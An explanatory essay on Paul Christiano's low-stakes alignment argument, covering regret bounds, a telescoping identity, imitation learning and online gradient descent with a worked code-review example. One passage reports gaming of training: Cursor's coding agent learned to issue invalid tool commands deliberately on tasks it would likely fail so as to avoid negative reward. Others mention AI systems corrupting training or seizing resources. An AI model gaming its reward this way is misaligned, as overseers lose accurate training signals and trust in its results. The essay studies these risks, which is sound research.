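# Regret bounds for AI systems trained online when single decisions carry low stakes, and the role of convexity

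## The low-stakes setting and what regret measures

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies systems that make decisions one after another and learn from the results. Its central results are regret bounds, which limit how much more such a system can lose over a sequence of decisions than some fixed alternative would have lost on the same sequence. In April 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems act as their overseers want), argued that a bound of this kind could cover one part of the alignment problem. An AI system's total performance should stay close to that of an aligned model if the training objective is right, no small number of decisions matters much, and developers keep retraining the system on the decisions it faces. The proof requires a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, which means that the loss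 at any point lies on or above every tangent to it. Neural networks do not meet that requirement, so the argument is unproven for them.

### A system that learns from its own decisions

The system receives a sequence of inputs, x₁ to x_T, and produces an output for each, y₁ to y_T. It contains a model, a function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Each output has a utility, which measures how good its results are, and the loss is minus the utility. Developers usually train such models by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They estimate the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, from a random sample of decisions. They then move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction and repeat the process with fresh data.

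Some commercial products already learn from their own use in this way. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain, Jackson and Kravtsov (2025) describe a model in the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion, and the company trains the model on those responses. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores 0, so the expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. They call the approach unusual, since most providers of language models trained on static datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model every few months. In March 2026, Jackson,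 Trapani and colleagues described the same approach for Cursor's coding agent in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, with a new version released as often as every five hours.

As a smaller example, suppose that a company uses an AI assistant to review proposed software changes. The assistant recommends approving each change or asks for a correction, and the company's engineers later find out how the change worked in practice. The assistant makes T = 10,000 decisions. The best and worst recommendations on any one change differ by at most ρ = 100 units of utility, so at most 1,000,000 units are at stake in total.

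### Regret

Regret is the total loss of the deployed sequence of models minus the total loss of a comparator, some other model or sequence of models, on the same decisions. If ℓₜ is the loss function at step t, θₜ the parameters in use at that step and u the parameters of a fixed comparator, then

Regret(u) = Σₜ ℓₜ(θₜ) − Σₜ ℓₜ(u),

where the sums run over all T steps. When the comparator is the single model that would have done best on the whole sequence, researchers call it the best model in hindsight. Nobody needs to know in advance which model that is. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, in which case regret per decision tends to zero.

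In the textbook *Online Learning*, Orabona (2019) introduces the idea with a guessing game. In each round an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared difference. One strategy is to guess the average of all the numbers so far. Orabona proves that the regret of this strategy, measured against the best single guess in hindsight, is at most 4 + 4 ln T, whatever numbers the adversary picks. The regret stays this small because round t can shift the average by only about 1/t, so the average hardly moves late in a long game. Over 10,000 rounds the regret is at most about 41, or 0.004 a round.

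A player can have low regret and still have a high loss. If the adversary alternates between 0 and 1, the best single guess is 0.5, which loses 0.25 in every round, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. The player can expect to lose about as much. Regret measures only the part of the loss that a better fixed choice would have avoided, so a regret bound is more useful the better its comparator is. For an AI system, the comparator that matters is an aligned model, one that acts as its overseers want and is about as capable as the deployed model.

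Regret comes from decision theory. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the measure in 1951 for a single decision. He called it "loss" and disliked the word "regret", which he found "charged with emotion". In 1957, James Hannan extended it to repeated games and gave an algorithm whose average regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

### Batch and online guarantees

Regret matters to the alignment argument because a bound on it requires no assumption about where the inputs come from. In another essay, *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano contrasts batch and online guarantees for a system that predicts sequences and is compared with a class C of other predictors. Under a batch guarantee, a system that has trained on enough examples will, in expectation, predict a new example from the same distribution almost as well as the best fixed predictor in C. An online guarantee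 limits how far the system's total performance can fall below that of the best fixed predictor in C, on any sequence of examples.

Christiano prefers the online guarantee. The batch guarantee is weaker, and he considers it almost impossible to use rigorously in practice because the data a system receives after training normally differ from the training data. He also thinks the online guarantee is nearly as easy to achieve. Orabona shows that an online algorithm with low regret also yields a batch guarantee when the data are independent draws from one distribution.

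In the code-review case, suppose the company switches after 6,000 reviews to a programming language the assistant has hardly seen. A batch guarantee from the first 6,000 reviews no longer applies, but an online guarantee still limits the total regret over all 10,000 reviews, as long as training continues.

However, the regret bound limits only the total. In this example, a regret of 10,000 units could come from 100 reviews that each go wrong by the full 100 units, possibly in a row. The bound also does not apply after developers stop training the model, which may then perform arbitrarily badly on new inputs. If no model in the comparison class can review code in the new language, the assistant may have low regret and still be useless for that language.

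### Christiano's definition of low stakes

An average-case guarantee is enough in the low-stakes setting because only the average matters there. Christiano informally calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Among other things, this requires that the AI systems be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or to seize resources from humans before retraining changes their behaviour.

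His formal version defines Uₜ(y) as the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. The stakes bound ρ is the largest possible difference Uₜ(y) − Uₜ(y′) between two outputs at the same step. The latency k is the training delay, meaning that developers can train on all data up to step t before the system has to make decision t + k. Under the low-stakes goal, the system's total utility may fall short of an aligned model's by at most O(ρk√T).

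The condition about later steps limits ρ to the consequences of a single decision. If the assistant approves a faulty change, ρ covers the damage that remains when every later review is sound, including a review that removes the fault. Later bad reviews count separately, at their own steps. The assumption concerns the environment, not the AI system, so a developer cannot satisfy it by supposing that the model has good intentions. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, adopt the definition for a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe to deploy. They try to make the assumption true by having the system do AI research in an offline datacentre, which its developers reset after each fixed period of work.

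The O notation in the goal omits a constant factor. If that factor is 1 and ρ = 100, the goal allows the following gaps.

| Decisions (T) | Total at stake (ρT) | Allowed gap, k = 1 | Allowed gap, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 20,000 (more than the total) |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 (1%) | 200,000 (20%) |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 100,000 (0.1%) | 2,000,000 (2%) |

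Down each column, the gap grows but its share of the total shrinks, and Christiano notes that this share eventually becomes small if a system stays in use for long enough. He calls the bound meaningful only when ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small relative to the total value at stake. For the code-review assistant with k = 20, ρk is 2,000 units, or 0.2% of the total, but the bound still allows a gap of a fifth of the total. With the constant at 1, the gap is smaller than the total at stake only if the latency k is less than √T, which is 100 reviews here.

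### Separating the objective from robustness

Researchers often divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of finding an objective that rewards what people actually want. Inner alignment, or robustness, is the problem of making sure the trained model pursues that objective even on inputs unlike those in training. Christiano studies low stakes because the setting isolates the problem of finding a good objective more precisely than the phrase "outer alignment" does.

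Ordinarily, developers have to anticipate the difficult inputs a system will meet after release, because a failure on one could be a disaster. Under low stakes, they can wait for those inputs to arrive and train on them. Distribution shift, a change in the kind of inputs the system receives, then causes only the losses that build up while the model adapts. In the earlier example of a switch to a new programming language, with a latency of 20 reviews, the assistant makes about 20 decisions before the first results from the new language affect its training. The losses from these decisions add up to at most 2,000 units. If the assistant needs another 30 reviews to catch up, the loss rises to at most 5,000 units, or 0.5% of the total.

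That sum is reassuring if there is only one switch. With a switch every hundred reviews and the same loss each time, the total could reach half of the maximum possible loss. The regret bound avoids this result because it compares the assistant with a single fixed model. If one set of parameters would have handled all the languages well, training should approach it, and later switches should cause smaller losses. If no such model exists, the bound may still hold but be little evidence that the assistant performs well.

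The objective remains a problem, because retraining adapts a model to whatever signal its developers supply. When the language changes, someone still has to judge correctly which reviews in the new language were good. More data does not correct a mistake in the signal. Jackson and colleagues describe a case in Cursor's coding agent, where the company at first discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Training then taught the agent to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, since these never earned a negative reward. The problem persisted through frequent updates until the developers changed how they scored such examples.

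Christiano thinks a looser statement of the problem would have misled him in two ways. If he had assumed that models generalise "correctly" whenever the objective is good, he might have overlooked how they generalise from questions people can evaluate to questions people cannot, which he regards as a core part of the problem. If he had assumed that models are "trying" to achieve a low training loss, he might have relied on incentives for very long-term predictions, an approach he considers close to a dead end. He divides alignment roughly into low stakes and the handling of catastrophes, and he also began with low stakes because it was the only part he knew how to define.

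### Harm in many small steps

Christiano argues that a situation can be very risky even if every individual decision is low-stakes. He is responding to the objection that the setting excludes the danger by assumption, since many accounts of AI risk involve a sudden and irreversible act, which low stakes rule out. He imagines a world with so many safeguards around infrastructure, government and personal choices that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If humans cannot understand what the AI systems are doing, the situation can still deteriorate piece by piece.

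Suppose, for example, that the code-review assistant's recommendations make the software slightly harder to maintain, a loss of 10 units per review, and that the engineers never notice. No single review comes near the limit of 100 units, but over 10,000 reviews the company loses 100,000. This is ten times the gap that the low-stakes goal allows when k = 1, so a system that met the goal could not do this much harm. But the system could meet the goal only if its training signal reflected a loss that the engineers do not see.

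The reply shows that the low-stakes problem is worth solving, but not that any important deployment is low-stakes. Buhl and colleagues expect the low-stakes assumption will probably fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They think it could plausibly hold for earlier systems under careful restrictions, and that such systems might do alignment research that helps prevent a later catastrophe.

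### What the argument requires

For the O(ρk√T) bound to hold and to be of use, six conditions have to be met:

- The loss is convex in the parameters that training adjusts, as it is not for neural networks.
- The comparator is one fixed model, although the aligned counterpart of a changing system would itself change.
- Feedback is good enough to train on, even if it covers only the outputs that the system actually gave.
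- Latency is short, so that the system makes few decisions before training can correct it.
- The objective is correct: what training rewards is what the overseers value.
- The stakes bound ρ is small relative to the total, which excludes any single decision that does catastrophic or irreversible harm.

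## Splitting total utility into single decisions

Online learning theory adds up losses from separate decisions, but the overseers of an AI system care about the result of a whole deployment, in which one decision can change the inputs to all later ones. Christiano connects the two with an identity that writes the deployed system's total shortfall as a sum of T terms, each about a single decision. The identity does not depend on convexity, so it also holds for neural networks.

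### The telescoping identity

Uₜ(y) is the expected utility given everything that happened before step t, including the system's earlier mistakes, and assuming aligned decisions after step t. Christiano also assumes that the system sometimes acts at random to explore, so that these conditional expectations are well defined.

Let yₜ be the deployed model's output, and y*ₜ the output that the aligned model would give in the same situation. A system that was aligned from the start would have an expected utility of U₁(y*₁). The deployed system ends up with U_T(y_T), since no decision follows the last one. Its regret is therefore

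Regret = U₁(y*₁) − U_T(y_T),

which is positive when the deployed system does worse. Christiano's text first writes this difference the other way round and later switches.

The next step compares Uₜ(yₜ) with Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁). In both, the deployed model acts up to and including step t, and the aligned model acts from step t + 1 onwards. The only difference is that by step t + 1 the next input has arrived. On average over what the world may do in between, the two are equal:

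E[Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁)] = Uₜ(yₜ).

Now take the difference Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ) at each step and add up all T of them. On average, the negative part of each difference cancels the positive part of the next, so only U₁(y*₁) and −U_T(y_T) remain. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. The result is

E[Regret] = E[ Σₜ ( Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ) ) ].

This is an online learning problem. If the loss ℓₜ(θ) is minus the average of Uₜ(y) over the outputs y of a model with parameters θ, the right-hand side is the regret against the aligned model. Developers who could compute Uₜ could train the system by SGD on an unbiased estimate of that loss, as Christiano proposes. The cancellation still holds if the aligned model changes from step to step, as long as every Uₜ refers to the same later models.

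The identity alone doesn't bound the regret tightly. No term exceeds the stakes bound ρ, so the total is at most ρT, which is the full amount at stake. A bound that grows with √T requires the terms to shrink on average as the system learns.

### A three-decision example

Suppose the code-review assistant makes only three decisions. It approves a first change that contains a fault, then approves a second change that builds on the faulty code. On the third change, it asks for an unnecessary correction.

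| Step | Deployed model | Aligned model, same situation | Uₜ(y*ₜ) | Uₜ(yₜ) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approves the fault | Asks for a correction | 240 | 200 | 40 |
| 2 | Approves code built on the fault | Asks for the fault to be removed first | 200 | 130 | 70 |
| 3 | Asks for a needless correction | Approves | 130 | 120 | 10 |

The differences add up to 120, which equals the aligned model's utility of 240 minus the assistant's 120. At step 2, the aligned model has to deal with a fault that it would never have let through. It gets no credit there for avoiding the fault, because the 40 units at step 1 already include that benefit.

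With chance events, the equality holds only on average. Suppose the second change has an even chance of touching the faulty code. U₂(y*₂) is then 180 if it does and 220 if it does not, which still averages 200. If the assistant again loses 70 and 10 units on its last two decisions, it finishes with 100 or 140. The differences add up to 120 in both cases, but the actual shortfall is 140 in the first case and 100 in the second.

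The definition of Uₜ also assigns harm that several decisions cause together to the decision after which an aligned successor can no longer prevent it. For example, three changes might be harmless separately but together expose a customer database and reduce utility by 10,000 units. Approving the first two loses nothing, because an aligned reviewer would still refuse the third. Approving the third loses the full 10,000, so the situation is not low-stakes with ρ = 100.

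### The performance difference lemma

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, already had this identity in another form. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent in a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its value V_π(s) is the expected reward from following it from state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Q_π(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in s and then following π. The advantage of the action is A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s).

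Their performance difference lemma compares any two policies π̃ and π. If η denotes a policy's expected value from the start, then

η(π̃) − η(π) = E[A_π(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the average runs over the states and actions that π̃ encounters. Let π̃ be the deployed model and π the aligned one. The advantage then corresponds to a term of Christiano's sum with the sign reversed, and 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the number of steps. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, proves the result by expanding the difference one step at a time. He leaves as an exercise the version for a fixed number of undiscounted steps, which is closest to Christiano's.

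Kakade and Langford compare two fixed policies, and their agent can restart from states drawn from a chosen distribution. Christiano's system, by contrast, changes as it trains and is deployed only once. The algebra still holds in his setting if the "state" includes the whole history and the policies may vary with time.

Kakade and Langford apply the result with the optimal policy as π̃ and the agent's current policy as π. The agent can then estimate the advantages by running its own policy, but it needs them in states that the optimal policy visits, which it may never reach. In one of their examples, two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With 50 states, an agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal, and until it does, it has no evidence about how to improve. They therefore assume that the agent can restart elsewhere.

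In Christiano's argument, the system trains in the states it reaches, so it needs no access to others. But the value of each decision is defined by assuming that an aligned model takes over afterward, and you can't measure that value by running the current system. The difficulty is therefore in evaluating decisions rather than exploring states, which fits his view that the main problem is to find a good objective.

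### Imitation learning with an expert at hand

In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying an expert, who can serve as the competent successor. The obvious method is to train on recordings of the expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a weakness of this method. A learner that errs with probability ε in situations the expert encounters can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations and then to more mistakes. With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

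Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner then trains on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats. In a racing game where the kart can fall off the track, a learner trained on a human expert's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were much alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off.

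The theory behind DAgger uses the same telescoping sum. If the learner departs from the expert in a fraction ε of the situations its own actions lead to, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. Here u, which plays the same role as ρ, is the most that one wrong action can add to the expert's future cost. For the code-review assistant, departing from the aligned recommendation in 2% of 10,000 reviews would add at most 100 × 10,000 × 0.02 = 20,000 units to the total cost.

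Ross and colleagues point out that u can grow in proportion to T in the worst case, but it stays constant if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. The same is true of ρ. Whether a deployment is low-stakes depends partly on how much damage an aligned successor could repair.

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. A car trained this way near a cliff can learn to drive over the edge, because the expert's actions are easy to imitate once the car is falling. Ross and Bagnell (2014) avoid this problem in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* by training on the expert's cost-to-go, the total future cost if the expert takes over. Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, runs the learner up to a random step, tries one action and hands control to the expert until the end. The cost from that step onwards is a direct sample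 of minus Uₜ, with the expert as the aligned successor.

The resulting policy's cost provably exceeds the expert's by at most T(ε_class + ε_regret), plus a term that tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. The learner's average regret, ε_regret, also tends to zero if the learner uses a suitable online algorithm. ε_class is how far the best policy available to the learner falls short of the best actions, as measured by the expert's cost-to-go, and more training does not remove it.

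This term can be large. In Ross and Bagnell's example, an expert driver takes a short, narrow road between cliffs instead of a longer, safe one. The learner heads for the narrow road too, although no policy available to it can manage that road, because the cost-to-go there is low for a driver as good as the expert. It eventually falls. A code-review assistant could likewise approve an ambitious redesign that only a better reviewer could guide to completion. Christiano's comparator is meant to be about as capable as the deployed model, which makes this less likely, but the bound still depends on training being able to find a model that matches the aligned one.

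Both imitation methods also differ from a deployment in that they repeat a task many times from the start, treat each batch of attempts as one round of online learning, and evaluate the final policy. The code-review assistant goes through its 10,000 changes once, and its mistakes along the way count.

### Inputs that react to the learner

The identity holds even if the system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, programmers who learn that the assistant approves careless work may submit more of it. The aligned model would have received better submissions, but each term of the sum compares the two models on the submissions the assistant actually receives.

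This also removes one obstacle to convexity. Ross and colleagues note that a policy's total loss is generally not convex in the policy, even if the loss in each state is, because changing the policy changes the states. The online version avoids this by taking the states at each step as given. *Online Learning with Continuous Variations* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) writes the loss as f_x(x′), where the learner's decision x determines the problem and x′ is the decision being evaluated in it. Static regret compares the learner's decisions with a single fixed decision by changing only x′. However, the paper's framework requires a given decision to produce the same loss function every time. Code review would not meet this requirement because the software keeps changing.

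Comparing models only in the situations the learner reaches can hide serious harm. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012), Arora, Dekel and Tewari argue that standard regret loses much of its meaning when the environment reacts. Standard regret compares the learner with an alternative that takes different actions, but it assumes the environment still responds to the learner's actions. An algorithm can then achieve low regret by causing situations in which the alternatives also do badly. If each careless submission loses the company 30 units whatever a reviewer recommends, 9,000 of them lose it 270,000 units, and regret that counts only immediate results includes none of this loss.

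Arora and colleagues propose replacing standard regret with policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with the loss an alternative would have incurred had it acted from the beginning. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation for standard regret against an adaptive opponent. But no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every environment. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, one first action leads to a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does. Standard regret is zero because all actions are equally bad from then on, but expected policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

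Christiano's total is a policy regret because U₁(y*₁) is the expected utility when an aligned model makes every decision. His identity turns it into a standard regret by replacing immediate results with Uₜ, which includes each decision's long-run effects. This works only when the comparator is the aligned model, since for any other comparator each term in the sum covers one output from that comparator followed by aligned decisions.

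The impossibility result is consistent with the low-stakes bound. In the example from the proof, the first action alone loses T − 1 units, so ρ is T − 1 and a bound of ρ√T exceeds the total at stake. The code-review case is low-stakes only if aligned reviewers could soon restore the programmers' habits. If an early approval did lasting damage to those habits, the resulting loss could exceed 100 units.

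Arora and colleagues obtain a positive result when the environment responds only to the current action and the previous m. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the comparator always takes the same action, one departure from that action affects at most m + 1 losses, so ρ is at most m + 1. Their learner sees only immediate losses, so it repeats each action for a batch of rounds longer than m and learns from the average. Batching makes regret grow with T^(2/3) instead of √T, which for T = 10,000 rounds is about 464 instead of 100, before constant factors.

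### An aligned successor that nobody has

AggreVaTe can evaluate an action by letting the expert finish the task. To measure one value of Uₜ in the same way, the company would have to hand all the remaining reviews to an aligned reviewer as capable as the assistant. It has no such reviewer, and if it did, it could deploy that reviewer instead of the assistant. It also cannot rerun the same months of software development to try a different recommendation.

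Christiano also accepts that nobody can compute the real utility differences, since the best decision may depend on facts that give no feedback until years later. He therefore aims only to guarantee that the system does about as well as the aligned model in subjective expectation, according to someone's beliefs at the time, rather than that it actually does so on every possible sequence.

Suppose a change makes the company's software depend on an outside library, and the overseers estimate a 10% chance that the library's developers will abandon it within five years, in which case the company would lose 90 units. The expected loss is 9 units, and the overseers can train on that figure today. The weaker guarantee does not rule out that the developers abandon the library and the company loses the full 90 units.

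The telescoping argument still works with subjective expectations if the overseers' beliefs are consistent over time, meaning that their estimate today equals the estimate they expect, on average, to hold tomorrow. If the overseers are always too optimistic and lower their estimate by 5 units after each review, the terms no longer cancel. Over 10,000 reviews, the total shortfall would exceed the sum of the single-decision differences by about 50,000 units, even if every recommendation looked right when the assistant made it.

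## How gradient descent bounds regret when the loss is convex

The telescoping identity does not bound the regret on single decisions. A proof from online convex optimisation shows that, with a form of gradient descent, this regret grows no faster than √T. Only one line of the proof requires the loss to be convex.

### Learning as a repeated game

Online convex optimisation treats learning as a game. In each round, a player picks a point θₜ from a set V, and an adversary then picks a loss function ℓₜ. The player loses ℓₜ(θₜ) and sees the function. The set and every loss function must be convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) addresses problems such as factory or farm production, where a producer commits to a plan before knowing what the products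 will be worth. For an AI system, θₜ is the set of parameters in use at decision t.

*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) explains why the game also needs limits on the losses and on the player's options. If the adversary could keep shrinking the scale of the losses, the player could never make up for a bad first round. If the player had infinitely many unrelated options, the adversary could penalise every option the player tried and leave others free of loss.

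The code-review assistant fits this game if its training adjusts a single number. Suppose the company has two review models, A and B, and the assistant follows B with probability p and A otherwise. If A's recommendation on change t would lose aₜ units and B's would lose bₜ, the expected loss is

ℓₜ(p) = (1 − p)aₜ + p bₜ.

This is a straight line in p, so it is convex. Its slope, bₜ − aₜ, is between −100 and 100 units. We assume for now that the company learns both aₜ and bₜ after each review.

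An obvious strategy is to follow whichever model has lost less so far. This kind of strategy works in the guessing game, where it amounts to guessing the average, but Orabona and Rakhlin (2008, *Lecture Notes on Online Learning*) both show that it can fail when losses are linear. Suppose B does better by 50 units on the first review, A by 100 on the second, B by 100 on the third, and so on. The leading model then always loses 100 units on the next review. Over 10,000 reviews, the assistant loses about 1,000,000 units, while either model alone would have lost about 500,000.

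### Online gradient descent

Online gradient descent reacts less to each result. After each decision, it moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of that decision's loss. If the step leads outside V, the algorithm then moves the parameters to the nearest point of V, an operation called projection:

θₜ₊₁ = Π(θₜ − η gₜ),

where gₜ is the gradient of ℓₜ at θₜ, Π is the projection and η is the step size. For the two review models, the gradient is the slope bₜ − aₜ, and projection keeps p between 0 and 1.

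With a step size of 0.0001, a difference of 100 units moves p by 0.01. On the alternating sequence, an assistant that starts at p = 0.5 therefore switches between 0.495 and 0.505 after the first few reviews. It loses about 505,000 units in total, or 5,000 more than the better of the two models.

### The proof, line by line

The proof tracks the distance between the current parameters and a fixed comparator u, which can be any point in V. Here ‖v‖ is the length of a vector v, and ⟨v, w⟩ is the inner product of v and w, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

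Projection never moves a point further from any point of V, so

‖θₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − η gₜ − u‖².

Expanding the square on the right gives

‖θₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − u‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, θₜ − u⟩ + η²‖gₜ‖².

Rearranging,

⟨gₜ, θₜ − u⟩ ≤ ( ‖θₜ − u‖² − ‖θₜ₊₁ − u‖² ) / (2η) + (η/2)‖gₜ‖².

None of this depends on the shape of the loss. The next line does:

**ℓₜ(θₜ) − ℓₜ(u) ≤ ⟨gₜ, θₜ − u⟩. (This line uses convexity.)**

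It holds because a convex loss lies on or above its tangent at θₜ, so the loss at u is at least ℓₜ(θₜ) + ⟨gₜ, u − θₜ⟩. Now combine the last two lines and add up all T steps. The squared distances telescope, which leaves

Regret(u) ≤ ‖θ₁ − u‖²/(2η) + (η/2) Σₜ ‖gₜ‖².

Let D be the diameter of V, the greatest distance between two of its points, and let G be an upper limit on the length of the gradients. Then the regret is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. The step size that makes this smallest is η = D/(G√T), which gives

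Regret(u) ≤ DG√T.

The bound holds for every u in V at once, so it limits regret relative to an aligned model if some fixed setting of the parameters in V produces one.

### What the convexity line does

Convexity guarantees that the loss at the current parameters exceeds the loss at u by at most the inner product of the gradient with the difference between the current parameters and u. Without convexity, this bound can fail. At a local minimum, for example, the gradient is zero, so the inner product is zero too, even though u may have a much lower loss. Gradient descent then stays at that minimum, and if the same loss recurs at every step, regret grows in proportion to T.

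Christiano describes the role of convexity differently in *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021). He writes that it makes the successive parameters of SGD optimal for a regularised loss, which is the past loss plus a penalty, here on distance from the starting parameters. The two accounts are compatible. Without projection, the parameters after t steps are θ₁ minus η times the sum of the gradients. This point minimises the sum of the tangents to the past losses plus ‖θ − θ₁‖²/(2η), whether or not the losses are convex. Convexity allows a guarantee about the tangents to carry over to the losses.

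A function is convex if it satisfies the inequality at every pair of points, but the proof requires the inequality only between the parameters that training passes through and the single comparator u. The inequality can even fail at some steps, as long as it holds when summed over all steps. Gradient descent could therefore still have low regret on a loss that is not convex. Researchers have measured how nearly the inequality holds when they train real networks.

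### The bound for two review models

In the two-model example, p lies between 0 and 1, so D = 1. The slope is at most 100, so G = 100. With T = 10,000, the best step size is 1/(100 × 100) = 0.0001 and the regret bound is 1 × 100 × 100 = 10,000 units. That is an average of 1 unit per decision, or 1% of the total at stake.

Each part of the bound corresponds to one source of regret. Steps that are too small make the assistant take too long to reach the better model, and steps that are too large make it overreact to single reviews.

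| Step size η | Cost of distance, D²/(2η) | Cost of overreaction, ηG²T/2 | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 50,000 | 500 | 50,500 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 50,000 | 50,500 |

On the alternating sequence, almost all of the 5,000 units of regret came from overreaction. Distance matters instead when B does better than A by 20 units on every review and the assistant starts at p = 0, using only A. Each review raises p by 0.002, so the assistant relies entirely on B after 500 reviews. By then it has lost 5,010 units more than B would have, and its regret stops growing. If B were better by 100 units, the assistant would switch fully after 100 reviews, and its regret would be 5,050. A larger difference increases the loss from each early mistake, but it also shortens the time the assistant needs to correct them.

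Zinkevich originally stated the result for a step size that shrinks over time, η = 1/√t at step t, and proved that regret is at most

D²√T/2 + (√T − 1/2)G².

With this version, developers do not need to know T in advance. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) points out that they do not need D or G either. But the rule can be a poor choice in practice. For the two review models, the bound is 995,050 units, almost everything at stake, because a step size of 1/√t is far too large for losses of up to 100 units. If the company measured the same losses in hundreds of units, G would be 1 and the bound would equal only 14,950 of the original units.

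Changing the unit of measurement should not affect how well a system learns. Orabona uses a similar example to argue that the step size has units of its own, so a rule such as 1/√t contains a hidden assumption about scale. Hazan gives the corrected rule η = D/(G√t), for which regret is at most 1.5 × DG√T. In the code-review case, that bound is 15,000 units, compared with 10,000 if the company knows T from the start.

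### Why a small ρ is not enough

Christiano's goal for the low-stakes setting is a gap of O(ρk√T), where k is the training delay. When the assistant learns from each review before the next one, k = 1 and the formula has ρ where the proof has DG. With two review models, these are equal, since D × G = 1 × 100 = ρ. But D limits how far a good model can be from the starting point, and G limits how steeply the loss can change as training moves the parameters, so neither measures stakes.

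The bound can grow even when ρ stays the same. Suppose the company sorts software changes into n types and the assistant keeps a separate probability p for each type. Each review concerns one type, so the gradient is still at most 100 units long, and a single decision can still lose at most ρ = 100. But the diameter of the set of parameters is now √n. With 100 types, the bound rises to 10 × 100 × 100 = 100,000 units, or 10% of the total. With 10,000 types, it is 1,000,000 units, which is the whole total, so it guarantees nothing. A better proof would not help, because the 10,000 reviews may all concern different types, and then nothing the assistant learns from one review helps it with another.

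Low stakes therefore don't guarantee low regret over a given number of decisions. The O notation treats D and G as independent of T, so the share of the total at stake that the system loses still tends to zero as T grows. But with 10,000 types, the company would need 100 million reviews to reduce the bound to 1% of that total.

A good starting point can greatly reduce the regret bound. With a fixed step size, the bound depends on the distance from the start to u rather than on the diameter of V, and it holds even if V is unbounded. Orabona considers this important because few practical applications have a bounded set of parameters. Suppose the company suspects that B is better and starts at p = 0.9. With a step size of 0.00001, regret against B is at most 1,000 units. If the suspicion is wrong, regret against A could be as high as 41,000 units by the same formula, because small steps move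 the assistant away from B slowly.

The ideal step size depends on the distance to the best model, which the developers do not know in advance. Orabona shows that no algorithm can achieve exactly the bound this step size would give. Parameter-free algorithms come close to it without requiring the distance as an input.

### Why √T is the best possible rate

Bartlett, Hazan and Rakhlin note in *Adaptive Online Gradient Descent* that no algorithm can improve on the √T regret rate for convex losses in general. An adversary who chooses losses by flipping coins is enough to show this.

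Suppose a fair coin decides, for each review, which of the two models loses 100 units and which loses nothing. Whatever p the assistant uses, its expected loss is 50 units per review, or 500,000 over 10,000 reviews. But one side of the coin will usually come up more often than the other, by an average of √(2T/π), or about 80 flips, so the model with the smaller total loss loses only about 496,000 units on average. The expected regret against that model is therefore about 4,000 units for any algorithm, and it grows with √T. An assistant that starts at p = 0.5 and uses the best step size for that start has a regret bound of 5,000 units, which is only about 25% higher.

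This result might seem to have no bearing on alignment, because the better model in the coin-flip game is better only by luck, while people would choose an aligned model for its quality. The expected regret against either model is zero if that model is chosen before the flips.

But the same rate returns if one model is slightly better and nobody knows which. Suppose the aligned model gives the right recommendation in 50.5% of reviews and the other model in the remaining 49.5%. The aligned model then gains an average of 1 unit per review over the other, or 10,000 units over the whole period, but chance typically shifts the difference between the two totals by about as much. If each model is equally likely to be the aligned one, the best the assistant can do is follow the one with the better record so far. It will still follow the worse model in about a quarter of the reviews and lose about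 2,600 units.

### When regret grows only logarithmically

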